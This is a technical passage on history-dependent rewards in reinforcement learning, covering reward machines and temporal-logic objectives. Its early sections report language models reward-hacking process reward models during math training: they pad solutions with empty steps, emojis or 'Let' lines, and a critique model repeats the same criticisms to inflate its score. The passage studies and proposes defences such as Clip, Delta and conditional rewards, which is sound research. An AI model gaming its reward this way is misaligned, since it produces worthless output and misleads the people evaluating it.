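They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its solutions soon became much longer, with many more steps. One sample answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It begins with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which name the stages of a solution without carrying them out. These steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consist of a single emoji or a word such as "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20.

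The return for this sample was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps, even if its return included the 5 points for a correct answer. A correct five-step solution earns at most 10.

Empty steps may have scored so well because of how the reward model was trained. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had a larger model continue the solution from that point eight times, and they counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The label therefore records only whether the solution can still succeed. An empty step does not make the problem harder to finish, so it will usually get the same label as the step before it, even though it contributes nothing.

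### Complete memory did not prevent the exploit

In the corridor, the designer could remove the exploit by recording whether the agent had already visited the checkpoint. Here, the policy and the reward model both received the whole solution as input, which was enough information to detect a repeated step. The scores fell from 0.98 to about 0.12 as the solution degenerated. But the training objective added up the scores, and 0.12 was still more than the model would get by stopping.

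This exploit also differs from the bicycle's because the model never returns to an earlier state, since the state is the text so far, which only grows. The model can still keep collecting reward because each new state offers a similar reward for a similar step that adds nothing. A designer who checks only for loops that return to the same state would miss this exploit.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the process reward. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

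r(k) = min(s(k) − η, 0).

If η is 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.12 earns −0.38. No step can earn a positive process reward, so adding steps can't raise the total. As a side effect, shorter solutions have fewer chances to lose reward, so the success reward is the model's only incentive to keep writing.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no process reward, since the success reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score:

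r(k) = s(k) − s(k+1) for k < K − 1,
r(K−1) = s(K−1),
r(K) = 0.

Suppose five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Their sum is 4.78. Under Delta, the steps earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, for a total of 0.98, which is the score of the first step. If the model then adds a hundred empty steps that score 0.12 each, the direct sum rises by 12 while the Delta total stays at 0.98.

The process rewards cancel in the same way when summed from any later step k onwards, leaving a total of s(k). Training therefore credits step k with its own score and the success reward, regardless of the later steps' scores.

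### How Delta differs from a potential

Delta and the potential-based reward that stopped the bicycle from circling both use differences that cancel when summed, but they subtract in opposite orders. If we used the score as a potential, without discounting, the reward for step k would be s(k) − s(k−1), and with a final potential of zero the process scores could not affect which choice is best. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to s(k), which depends on the choice. Delta is meant to change what the model writes, and the theorem about potentials doesn't cover it.

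Delta's reward for a step also depends on the next step, so the trainer can compute it only once the model has written that next step. Policy-gradient training, the method used here, normally credits an action only with the rewards that come after it. This is safe when earlier rewards can't depend on later actions, but under Delta, a high score for step k lowers the reward of step k − 1. Delta can guide individual steps because the training ignores this reduction when it credits step k. If the training counted the reduction, step k's score would cancel out, and only the success reward would remain for every step after the first.

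In effect, Delta gives the process scores a horizon of one step and the success reward a horizon that covers the whole solution. This change in how far ahead training counts the scores removes the gain from padding. The policy and the reward model have no more memory than before.

The model still has a slight incentive to add unnecessary steps. Every step except the last gets its own score in addition to credit for the final answer, so adding a step before finishing can earn up to 1 extra, compared with 5 for a correct answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because clipped scores are never positive.

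### What the changes did for accuracy

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and with sampling, where it picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. The table gives the 1.5B model's results on MATH, after five epochs (passes through the training questions) unless otherwise noted.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
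|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success + raw process scores, 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + normalised process scores, 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success + normalised process scores, 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
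| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Raw process scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its level before any training. Normalising the scores with a standard method only delayed the collapse. The outcome reward model, which estimates whether the final answer is right, made almost no difference, probably because the success reward already supplies that information more accurately.

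Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but they improved little on the success reward alone. Delta raised greedy accuracy by 0.10 percentage points (5 of the 5,000 MATH test problems), and the two together raised it by 0.86 points (43 problems). The choice of test problems alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 0.65 points, and Gao and colleagues do not report repeated training runs.

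They also tried the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, the combination changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points across all six models, with an average of +0.36. Sampling accuracy rose for all six, by 1.24 points on average. This consistent rise suggests a real but small benefit. A designer who can check final answers could avoid the exploit by leaving out the process reward model, and would lose about a point of accuracy.

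### Why adjusting for length was not enough

If the exploit makes solutions longer, an obvious remedy is to adjust the reward for length. Gao and colleagues tested this on solutions they had padded themselves. They made three padded versions of a correct solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. One had nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, one repeated a middle step, and one repeated the final sentence, "The answer is: 110". A reward fails the test if it gives a padded version a higher return than the original.

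A length penalty failed on all three. The paper describes it as a constant penalty per step. Under that version, repeating a step adds reward whenever the step's score exceeds the penalty. The formula in the paper instead subtracts k × c from step k, so the penalty grows with each step. With c = 0.01, copies of a step that scores 0.9 still add reward until about step 90. A larger penalty would stop this sooner, but it would also lower the reward for solutions that need many steps without repetition.

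Length normalisation replaces the total score with the average score per step. This failed when the model repeated its final sentence, because adding a step that scores above the average raises it, and a correct final answer is likely to score well. For example, if five steps average 0.8, adding twenty copies of a sentence that scores 0.95 raises the average to 0.92.

Raw scores gave high rewards to the versions padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step. Clip and Delta kept the returns of both versions bounded, and under Clip the return fell further as the padding grew.

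### Multiplying probabilities instead of adding scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the score means. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, trains a model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is the first wrong one, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still right after step t is then a product:

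S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Step t receives a reward of log(1 − h(t)), which is never above zero. The rewards for a whole solution add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution is right. Five steps, each with a 2 per cent risk of error, receive a total of −0.10. Adding a hundred empty steps, each with a 1 per cent risk, would lower the total to −1.11. Padding therefore lowers the total reward unless the model assigns the empty steps zero risk, in which case the total stays the same.

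The reward explicitly depends on whether all earlier steps were correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that most process reward models judge each step in isolation. The reward model in the previous experiment also read the whole solution so far, so this isolation can't be due to its input. The two methods differ in how they train the scores and how they combine them.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from the theorem about potentials, using log S(t) as the potential and no discounting. The theorem guarantees that policies optimal under the original reward stay optimal, but in their main experiment the original reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. If they had set the potential to zero at the end of the run, all solutions would have received the same total reward. The whole training signal therefore comes from the final potential, log S(T). This signal is an estimated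 success reward divided among the steps, so a wrong solution that the reward model rates as correct would still receive a high return.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking its answers against the correct ones. To measure repetition, they calculated the share of word pairs in a solution that had already appeared in it, did the same for word triples, and used the larger share. With an ordinary process reward model, this measure came close to its maximum of 1 while the reward rose and accuracy fell. One solution to a problem about an arithmetic sequence ended in line after line of "Let" and "Let9". The same thing happened with PQM, a method that learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other, but not with Conditional Reward Modeling.

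The new reward also led to slightly higher accuracy than a success reward based on the correct answers, with 77.8 against 76.2 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition, accuracy was 43.3 against 30.0 per cent, a difference of only four problems. Combining both rewards gave 33.3 per cent on AIME 2024 but raised accuracy on the other five test sets, so the AIME result is probably quite noisy.

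A further experiment shows that keeping rewards below zero isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the scores from the ordinary process reward model and from PQM, the models' solutions shrank instead of growing. This makes sense if every step lowers the total reward, because a very short solution then loses the least. Solutions also shrank when the reward was 1 − h(t) without the logarithm, which is harder to explain because each step then adds a positive reward. All three variants scored 71.4 per cent on the 500 MATH problems. A reward that discourages padding can thus encourage a model to leave out steps, unless the final score falls enough when the solution is incomplete.

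### A judge that repeated its criticisms

Reward models can themselves be language models trained by reinforcement learning, and they can learn the same exploit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. In their tests, even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons, so the researchers added a process reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human-written critique.

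The process reward at first measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that also appeared in the model's critique. Extra points can't lower recall, so the model learned to write too many. A later version used F1, which also takes into account the share of the model's points that match the critic's. Later in training, responses still grew very long, and the choices became less accurate while the process reward rose. The model had learned to repeat identical criticisms.

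Repeating a point should not increase F1 if the scorer counts distinct points, but the scorers were language models, and the repetition presumably led them to miscount. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scorer to check first whether the critique makes the same point several times and, if so, to give it a score of zero.

This instruction makes the reward depend directly on earlier text. It resembles rewarding the checkpoint only once, but is harsher because a single repeated point cancels the reward for the entire critique. The scorer must also recognise repetition, which may be difficult if the model learns to paraphrase. Wang and colleagues report the problem and the new instruction as practical observations, without measuring how often critiques repeated themselves before and after the change.

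### Judging only up to the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring every step. It builds on GRPO, a training method that samples several solutions to a problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each token (a word or part of a word). In ordinary GRPO, all tokens in a wrong solution get the same negative advantage, including those in correct steps.

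Cliff uses a second language model, the teacher, to find the first mistake in each wrong solution. Tokens from the mistake onward keep the negative advantage. Earlier tokens get λ times the advantage of a correct solution, where the designer chooses λ. The method then subtracts the average advantage over all tokens.

Whether the old exploit comes back depends on λ. Suppose the model writes two correct and two incorrect solutions of 100 tokens each, and both incorrect ones go wrong after 60 tokens. The advantages are then as follows.

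| Tokens | GRPO | Cliff, λ = 1 | Cliff, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a correct solution | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| In a wrong solution, before the mistake | −1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| In a wrong solution, from the mistake on | −1 | −1.6 | −1.3 |

With λ = 1, training encourages everything before the mistake as strongly as it encourages a correct solution, so a model that keeps failing can still collect positive advantages by padding its solutions with harmless text before the error. Han and colleagues set λ to 0 to avoid this growth in length. They also treat any solution that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first token.

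In the example, correct steps in a failed solution therefore get a negative advantage, though a less negative one than the steps that follow. The paper's summary, by contrast, describes the advantage for the correct part as positive. The method removes most of the penalty for correct steps but does not reward each one.

The advantage of a token depends on whether the solution already contains a mistake. As in the corridor, one bit of information about the past is enough, but here a language model, the teacher, has to supply it. Han and colleagues tested three teachers on 50 correct and 50 wrong human-annotated solutions. Given a correct reference solution, the teachers judged 91 to 93 per cent of the solutions correctly, and they placed the first mistake on average 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from where the annotators had placed it. With a wrong reference solution, accuracy fell to between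 51 and 81 per cent. During training, Cliff therefore uses the teacher only on problems that the teacher has solved correctly, and applies ordinary GRPO to the rest.

Han and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Phi-4-mini-Instruct. They report an average improvement of 7 per cent over GRPO across twelve combinations of model, teacher and task.

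## Tasks with an order of events: reward machines and temporal logic

Rewarding a checkpoint only once requires one bit of history. Many tasks need a longer record because some events must happen in the right order and others must not happen at all. A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps this record and uses it to set the reward. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) simplified the definition and tested the idea more widely.

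The running example is an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee by entering a cell with a coffee station, and delivers it by entering the office. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver a coffee without breaking any decorations.

A reward machine for this task has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state u₀. After each step, a detector reports which events have just occurred, such as "coffee" or "office". One rule then gives the machine's next state, and another gives the reward:

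u′ = δᵤ(u, events), r = δᵣ(u, events).

For the office, the two rules fit into a short table.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

In the general definition, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also include, for example, a small penalty for using force.

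### One delivery, step by step

Suppose the agent starts in cell (4, 6), with a coffee station one cell to its left and the office two cells below.

| Move | Cell | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | end | 1 |

An agent that skips the coffee and goes straight down makes the same final move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but earns 0 because the machine is still in u₀, where entering the office changes nothing. If we describe the situation only by the agent's cell, the reward for that move depends on history.

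As in the corridor, adding the record to the state makes the reward memoryless again. Stepping down from (4, 5) earns 1 in machine state u₁ and 0 in machine state u₀. The next pair (cell, machine state) also depends only on the current pair and the action, because the environment determines the next cell and the events, and the events determine the next machine state.

The policy needs both parts of the pair as input. In the delivery above, the agent passes through (4, 6) twice and must go left the first time and down the second. A policy that takes only the cell as input and always goes left from there never delivers the coffee, just as the agent in the corridor gets stuck without its one bit.

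### What the machine prevents, and what it cannot record

Whether a reward machine prevents repetition depends on where the designer puts the rewards. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for picking up coffee, to help the agent learn. If the machine gives this reward only when it moves from u₀ to u₁, the agent can collect it once per run, because no transition leads back to u₀.

Now suppose the machine also gives a reward of 0.1 for the coffee event in u₁. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so it can trigger the coffee event at every step by pushing against the wall beside the coffee station. Counting from the first pick-up, pushing forever gives a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while delivering the coffee gives 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.83. An agent that maximizes return will therefore keep pushing against the wall, even though the machine has the same states as before and the policy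 still observes them.

A designer may forget to penalise some kind of damage, or the agent may find an unintended way to earn reward. If the designer leaves decorations out of the table, for example, the agent will walk over them whenever that is the shorter route. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that reward machines do not in general address these problems, though the machines may make it easier to specify tasks that unfold over time.

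Reward machines are also limited in which histories they can distinguish. They can represent any reward that depends on finitely many regular expressions over the steps so far, which covers sequences, loops, conditions and tasks whose parts can come in any order. However, they can't count without limit. A few extra states let a machine reward only the third visit to a cell, but a machine with ten states must be in the same state after at least two of the first eleven visits, and from then on it treats those two histories identically. A reward of 1/n for the nth visit therefore needs another kind of memory.

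### Learning with a machine that the agent knows

Since somebody has to program the reward anyway, the agent can have access to the reward machine as well as to the rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this access in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), which lets the agent learn more from each step. If the agent enters the office without coffee, it would ordinarily learn only that this earned nothing. With the machine, it can also work out what the same step would have earned with coffee, and learn from both cases. For each step, CRM produces one such experience for every machine state.

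A second method, HRM, trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, such as "get the coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each transition's policy receives a bonus for completing that transition, and its training doesn't account for anything that happens afterwards.

In a test on Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner, agents received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points A and B. By the end of training, agents with CRM completed 9 laps on average in 1,000 steps, and agents with HRM about 6. The CRM agents learned to slow down before each turning point. The HRM agents reached it at full speed and overshot, because their training objective ended there. In the office, HRM agents similarly go to the nearest coffee station even when another one would shorten the whole trip. The HRM agents had a correct record of the past, but part of their training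 used too short a horizon.

A third agent received the machine state as input but learned only from its actual experience. After 30 million steps and more than three days of training, it still did no better than a random policy. The machine state supplied the history needed to make the task solvable in principle, but the agent almost never completed a lap by chance, so it had almost no reward to learn from.

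The ranking changed on another Half-Cheetah task, in which the agent had to run through a series of points and earned a reward of 1,000 at the last one. HRM reached the last point in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and needed 120 steps in some runs, because imagining a different machine state rarely produced a reward.

Both methods require more computation. A single office task took 12 seconds with CRM and 16 with HRM, compared with 2.5 without them. Learning ten tasks together in a Minecraft-like grid took 49 minutes with CRM and 62 with HRM, compared with 1.3 without them.

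Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive a potential from the machine automatically. For the office with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the coffee, −1 after it and 0 at the end of the run. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first move therefore gets 0.9 immediately. Because the final potential is zero, every other policy gains the same 0.9 in total, so the shaping does not favour breaking decorations and the best policy is unchanged. In the grids, this shaping sped up ordinary learning and CRM, but it did not help in the continuous environments.

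### Machines learned from experience

An agent that isn't given a reward machine can try to learn one. In Gaon and Brafman's method, the agent stores the runs that led to a reward and those that did not, and an algorithm finds an automaton that separates them. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state, and the agent keeps exploring and revises the automaton when a new run contradicts it. For one of the two automaton-learning algorithms they use, Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy, provided that the reward depends on a pattern in the history that a finite automaton can recognize and that the agent never stops trying every action.

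A learned reward machine can also represent parts of the environment that the agent can't see. In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues put an agent in a building where it sees only its current room. In one task, a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of two others. In a second, the agent needs two keys to open two doors but can carry only one key at a time. In a third, a symbol in one room shows which symbol to visit elsewhere.

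Their method searches for a machine that predicts which events can come next. For example, if the agent finds a single key in the red room, the other must be in the blue room, and a good machine has a state that records this. Whenever the agent observes something that the current machine rules out, the method adds the run to its data and searches again. The researchers prove that a machine with all the necessary memory exists if the agent can have only finitely many distinct beliefs about the hidden state.

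Across 30 runs per task, agents with learned reward machines earned far more reward than agents that saw their last ten observations or used a learned recurrent summary. The other agents beat a random policy but made little progress, even after five million steps. The plots compare their best performance with the median for the learned machines, which favours the other agents. But the method depends on hand-written detectors for room colours, objects and carried keys, so the researchers had already decided which events might be worth remembering.

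In all this work, the learned machine describes the reward and the environment as they are. It can help an agent that is stuck because it has lost track of the task. But if the designer's reward gives points for pushing against a wall, a correctly learned machine will include those points too.

### When the detector is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the detector is always right. Real detectors are cameras, sensors or learned classifiers, and their errors can put the reward machine in the wrong state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) examines how these errors affect the coffee task.

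Suppose the coffee sensor is 99 per cent accurate, both when there is coffee in the cell and when there isn't. The office has 108 cells, two of which have coffee. If the agent checked every cell once, the sensor would give an average of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 correct detections and 0.01 × 106 = 1.06 false alarms. So when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the cell contains any is only 1.98/3.04, or 65 per cent.

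An agent that treats the sensor's reading as correct will often walk to the office without coffee. Parac and colleagues instead give the policy a probability for each machine state, here about 35 per cent for u₀ and 65 per cent for u₁, updated after every step. They also use these probabilities to compute the training reward, which at each step is the increase in the estimated probability that the agent has succeeded minus the increase in the estimated probability that it has failed.

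The update treats every reading as independent evidence. If the agent stands still at the coffee station and the sensor keeps firing, the estimated probability of having coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then to 96 per cent, although the agent has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues call this a known weakness and report that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

It could still matter for exploitation, because the same estimates determine the reward. Suppose the agent does have coffee, and the office sensor, also 99 per cent accurate overall, always wrongly detects an office in one particular cell. Because only one of the 108 cells is an office, the first detection puts the estimated probability of delivery at 48 per cent, and a second in the same cell raises it to 73 per cent. The method ends the run once this probability reaches 50 per cent, so the agent would receive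 a reward of 0.73 for a delivery that never happened. The agent couldn't discover the mistake from its own memory, because the reward and the policy rely on the same faulty record.

One experiment shows a milder form of this problem. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the small probability of a false completion built up step by step and could end runs early. This affected the hand-written machine more than the learned one, because the learned one accumulated false completions more slowly.

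The learning method, Prob-IRM, samples several possible event sequences from each noisy run and looks for a simple reward machine that explains most of them. It may leave unlikely sequences unexplained, with a penalty for doing so. It assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising. When this information conflicts too often with the machine's estimates, the method learns a new machine.

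Parac and colleagues tested sensors that were correct 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. In most of these tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. At all three accuracy levels, Prob-IRM solved the coffee task and a version with coffee and mail about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written reward machine, though it took longer. On a task with four locations to visit in order, it succeeded at 100 and 90 per cent accuracy but did worse at 80, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that treats every detection as correct did well on these tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones, and it failed to converge on the four-location task under noise.

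Longer sequences are still difficult. At 80 per cent detection accuracy, performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If every location needs one correct detection and errors are independent, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent of successful runs of length five contain no errors, so the method has few error-free examples to learn from. The search for a reward machine also slowed training, taking 27 per cent of the training time on average for the four-location task at this noise level, and 75 per cent in the worst case.

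Ignoring uncertain detections is an unreliable substitute. With sensors that were right 80 per cent of the time, accepting every detection above a 70 per cent threshold worked well on the coffee task, but a 90 per cent threshold rejected every detection, so the agent could not learn.

A learned machine may also leave out a step that matters. If the only way to the office is past the coffee station, the simplest machine that fits the data rewards any arrival at the office. This causes no problems with the original layout, but if somebody later opens a second door, the machine will also reward arriving without coffee.

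### Requirements that never end

Some tasks, unlike a delivery, never end. A patrol robot should keep returning to a location, and a controller should never enter an unsafe state. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Always eventually at A" means that the robot visits A infinitely often, and "eventually always in the safe zone" means that from some moment on it stays in the safe zone.

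No finite run can settle whether the robot has met either of these, so an automaton for them needs a different rule for success. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that uses accepting transitions infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, with one "bad" set and one "good" set in each pair. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions occur only finitely often and the good ones infinitely often.

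In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues combined a Rabin automaton with the environment, as with a reward machine, and attached rewards to the transitions. For each pair, they defined a reward function that gives a positive reward R₊ for a good transition, a penalty −R₋ for a bad one and 0 otherwise. They claimed that if some policy meets the requirement with certainty, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the reward also meets it with certainty, provided the discount factor is high enough and the penalty is large enough.

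Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is false. For example, suppose a robot has to settle permanently in either room A or room B. It is placed in one of them at random, and can either stay there or try to cross to the other. Crossing works half the time, and otherwise the robot falls down a shaft from which it can't return. The robot should stay where it is, because it then meets the requirement with certainty.

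Suppose a Rabin automaton has one pair for each room. For the first pair, being in A is good and being anywhere else is bad. With rewards of +1 for good and −1 for bad, and γ = 0.95, a robot that starts in B and stays there gets a return of −20. If it tries to cross instead, it gets −1 for that step and then has an equal chance of +20 and −20, so its expected return is −1. The robot therefore crosses, and half the time it ends up in the shaft. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the penalty per step is the same for staying in B as for lying in the shaft. The second pair has the same problem with the rooms swapped.

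Under either reward, the robot that maximises its return fails in a quarter of runs, even though it sees its exact position and the automaton's state, and its reward comes directly from a correct statement of the task. The failures come from the translation, which has to choose one pair in advance although the right pair depends on where the robot lands. A designer could build another automaton for this requirement with a single pair, but Hahn and colleagues note that for every n, some requirements need at least n pairs.

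### Paying for frequency instead of certainty

Rewarding accepting transitions has another fault, regardless of the number of pairs. The reward depends on how often these transitions occur, but the requirement is only that they keep occurring. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first always uses an accepting transition every ten steps and never uses a bad one. The second has a 0.5 probability of using an accepting transition at every step and a 0.5 probability of never using one. The first policy is certain to meet the requirement, while the second meets it with probability 0.5. But if each accepting transition earns 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5.

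Hahn and colleagues replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no bad transitions and is deterministic after its first accepting transition. They then reduce the requirement to reaching a target. Suppose each accepting transition has a 1 per cent chance of ending the run with a reward of 1, and rewards are not discounted. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is then certain to end with this reward, however rare those transitions are. The first policy has an expected reward of 1 and the second 0.5, which are their probabilities of meeting the requirement.

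The method still needs a suitable probability of ending at each accepting transition. Suppose one policy uses exactly 100 accepting transitions and then no more, so it never meets the requirement, while another meets it 60 per cent of the time. If the probability is 1 per cent, the first policy earns 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63 and can look better than the second, which earns at least 0.6. If it is 0.1 per cent, the first earns only 0.10. The approximation becomes exact as the probability shrinks to zero, but how small it has to be depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) makes the same objection to earlier methods in general, that they may miss the best policy unless somebody knows the right value of such a parameter.

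*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses limit-deterministic automata for LTL requirements, because both Rabin automata and ordinary Büchi automata cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

### Why no fixed discounted reward works for every environment

A better choice of rewards can't remove the problem altogether. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that for some LTL requirements, no reward machine and discount factor chosen without knowing the environment's transition probabilities will work for all possible probabilities. Under some probabilities, a policy can maximise reward without being optimal for the requirement.

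The requirement "eventually reach the goal" shows why. Suppose a robot has two actions. The "fast" action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys the robot. The "slow" action reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, so it can try again.

If p is greater than zero, however small, a robot that always chooses "slow" is certain to reach the goal eventually, so it should never risk "fast". If p is zero, "slow" never works, and the robot should choose "fast" at some point. Suppose a discounted reward favors the correct behavior when p is zero. Then some policy that uses "fast" must have a higher return than always choosing "slow", by some margin. Raising p from zero to a tiny positive number hardly changes the discounted returns, because any difference comes very late and is discounted to almost nothing. The policy that uses "fast" therefore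 still has the higher return, even though always choosing "slow" is now correct. This argument depends only on the discounting, so adding states to the reward machine doesn't solve the problem.

The same example shows why learning is hard even without a translation. An agent that has tried "slow" a million times without success can't tell whether p is zero or one in a billion, and the best policy differs between the two cases. An algorithm is PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with high probability, the number of times it proposes a clearly inferior policy stays below a bound. This bound may depend on the problem's size and the required accuracy, but not on p. Alur and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for reaching a goal or for always staying safe, although efficient ones exist for discounted rewards.

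### Long-run averages and weaker requirements

One response is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run instead of a discounted return. In the example with two actions, let each step spent at the goal earn 1. Always choosing "slow" then averages 1 for every positive p, because a finite wait, however long, doesn't affect the average over an infinite run. If p is zero, "slow" averages 0. "Fast" averages 0.9. Unlike a discounted return, the average for "slow" can jump, and it does so exactly where the best policy changes.

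Using average rewards doesn't by itself solve the problem of frequency, since the policy that earned 0.5 per step above was the worse one. The translation must set the rewards so that only the chance of success matters. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a translation to average rewards that preserves optimal policies for LTL and for the somewhat larger class of ω-regular requirements, so an agent can solve a single standard problem without guessing a parameter. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies the average-reward approach to tasks that continue indefinitely, and considers ω-regular requirements together with goals for the long-run average payoff.

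This change doesn't make learning faster in the worst case. PAC algorithms don't exist for average rewards either, so an agent can approach the best policy only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. An agent whose training stops after a fixed number of steps may still follow a policy that the translation correctly ranks as poor.

Another response is to weaken the requirement until a discounted reward can express it. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a version of the logic in which satisfying a condition later counts for less. PAC algorithms exist for this logic because small changes in the environment's probabilities no longer drastically change which policies are nearly optimal. If every operator uses the same discount factor, there is also a reward machine whose discounted return matches the requirement exactly, and a policy with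 finite memory is optimal. If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) describes methods such as Hahn's as also pursuing a relaxed requirement at any fixed setting of their parameters, and conjectures that this relaxed requirement is PAC-learnable.

The relaxed requirement can rank policies differently from the original. If reaching the goal later counts for less, with γ = 0.95 and p = 0.01, always choosing "slow" is worth 0.16 and "fast" is worth 0.86. Under the relaxed requirement, it is therefore optimal for the agent to take a 10 per cent risk of destroying itself to save time.

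## The same history-dependent reward with and without memory in the policy

In the corridor, we could calculate what an agent loses when its reward depends on history that its policy can't see. Early, Bewley and colleagues came close to measuring that loss in trained agents (*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, 2022). They gave some agents the true reward and the hidden variable it depended on, and gave others only the reward.

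Four of their five tasks take place in a 1-by-1 square. At each step the agent moves 0.1 up, down, left or right, or stays still, and the simulator adds a little random noise. Each run lasts 100 steps. The fifth task is a modified Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land, wait for 50 steps, take off and hover until step 500. The last column gives the highest return among the example runs in the paper.

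| Task | Reward per step | Missing from the state | Best example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 in the treasure zone for the first 50 steps, then +1 | the time | 50 |
| Moving | +1 in a treasure zone that slides left and right | where the zone is and which way it is moving | 95 |
| Key | +1 in the treasure zone, but only after a visit to the key zone | whether the agent has the key | 90 |
| Charger | the current charge, paid in the treasure zone; each step in a charging zone adds 0.02, up to 1 | the charge | 44.2 |
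| Lunar Lander | +1 on the pad at first, then rewards for leaving the ground and hovering | the number of steps spent on the pad | about 660 |

In the square, the agent observes only its own coordinates. In the lander task, it observes the lander's position, speed and tilt, and whether each leg touches the ground, but it can't determine from these whether it has waited for 10 steps or 50.

Agents without the hidden variable performed poorly, as Early and colleagues expected. The paper plots their returns but doesn't describe their behaviour. We can still work out what such agents could have achieved from the rules of the tasks.

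### What a policy could do without the variable

In Timer, if the agent reaches the treasure zone after five steps and stays there, it loses 45 and then gains 50, for a total of 5. With the discount used in training, γ = 0.99, the same run has a return of about −11 because the losses come first. Staying out of the zone gives 0, so an agent that appears to ignore the treasure may be choosing the better of these two options.

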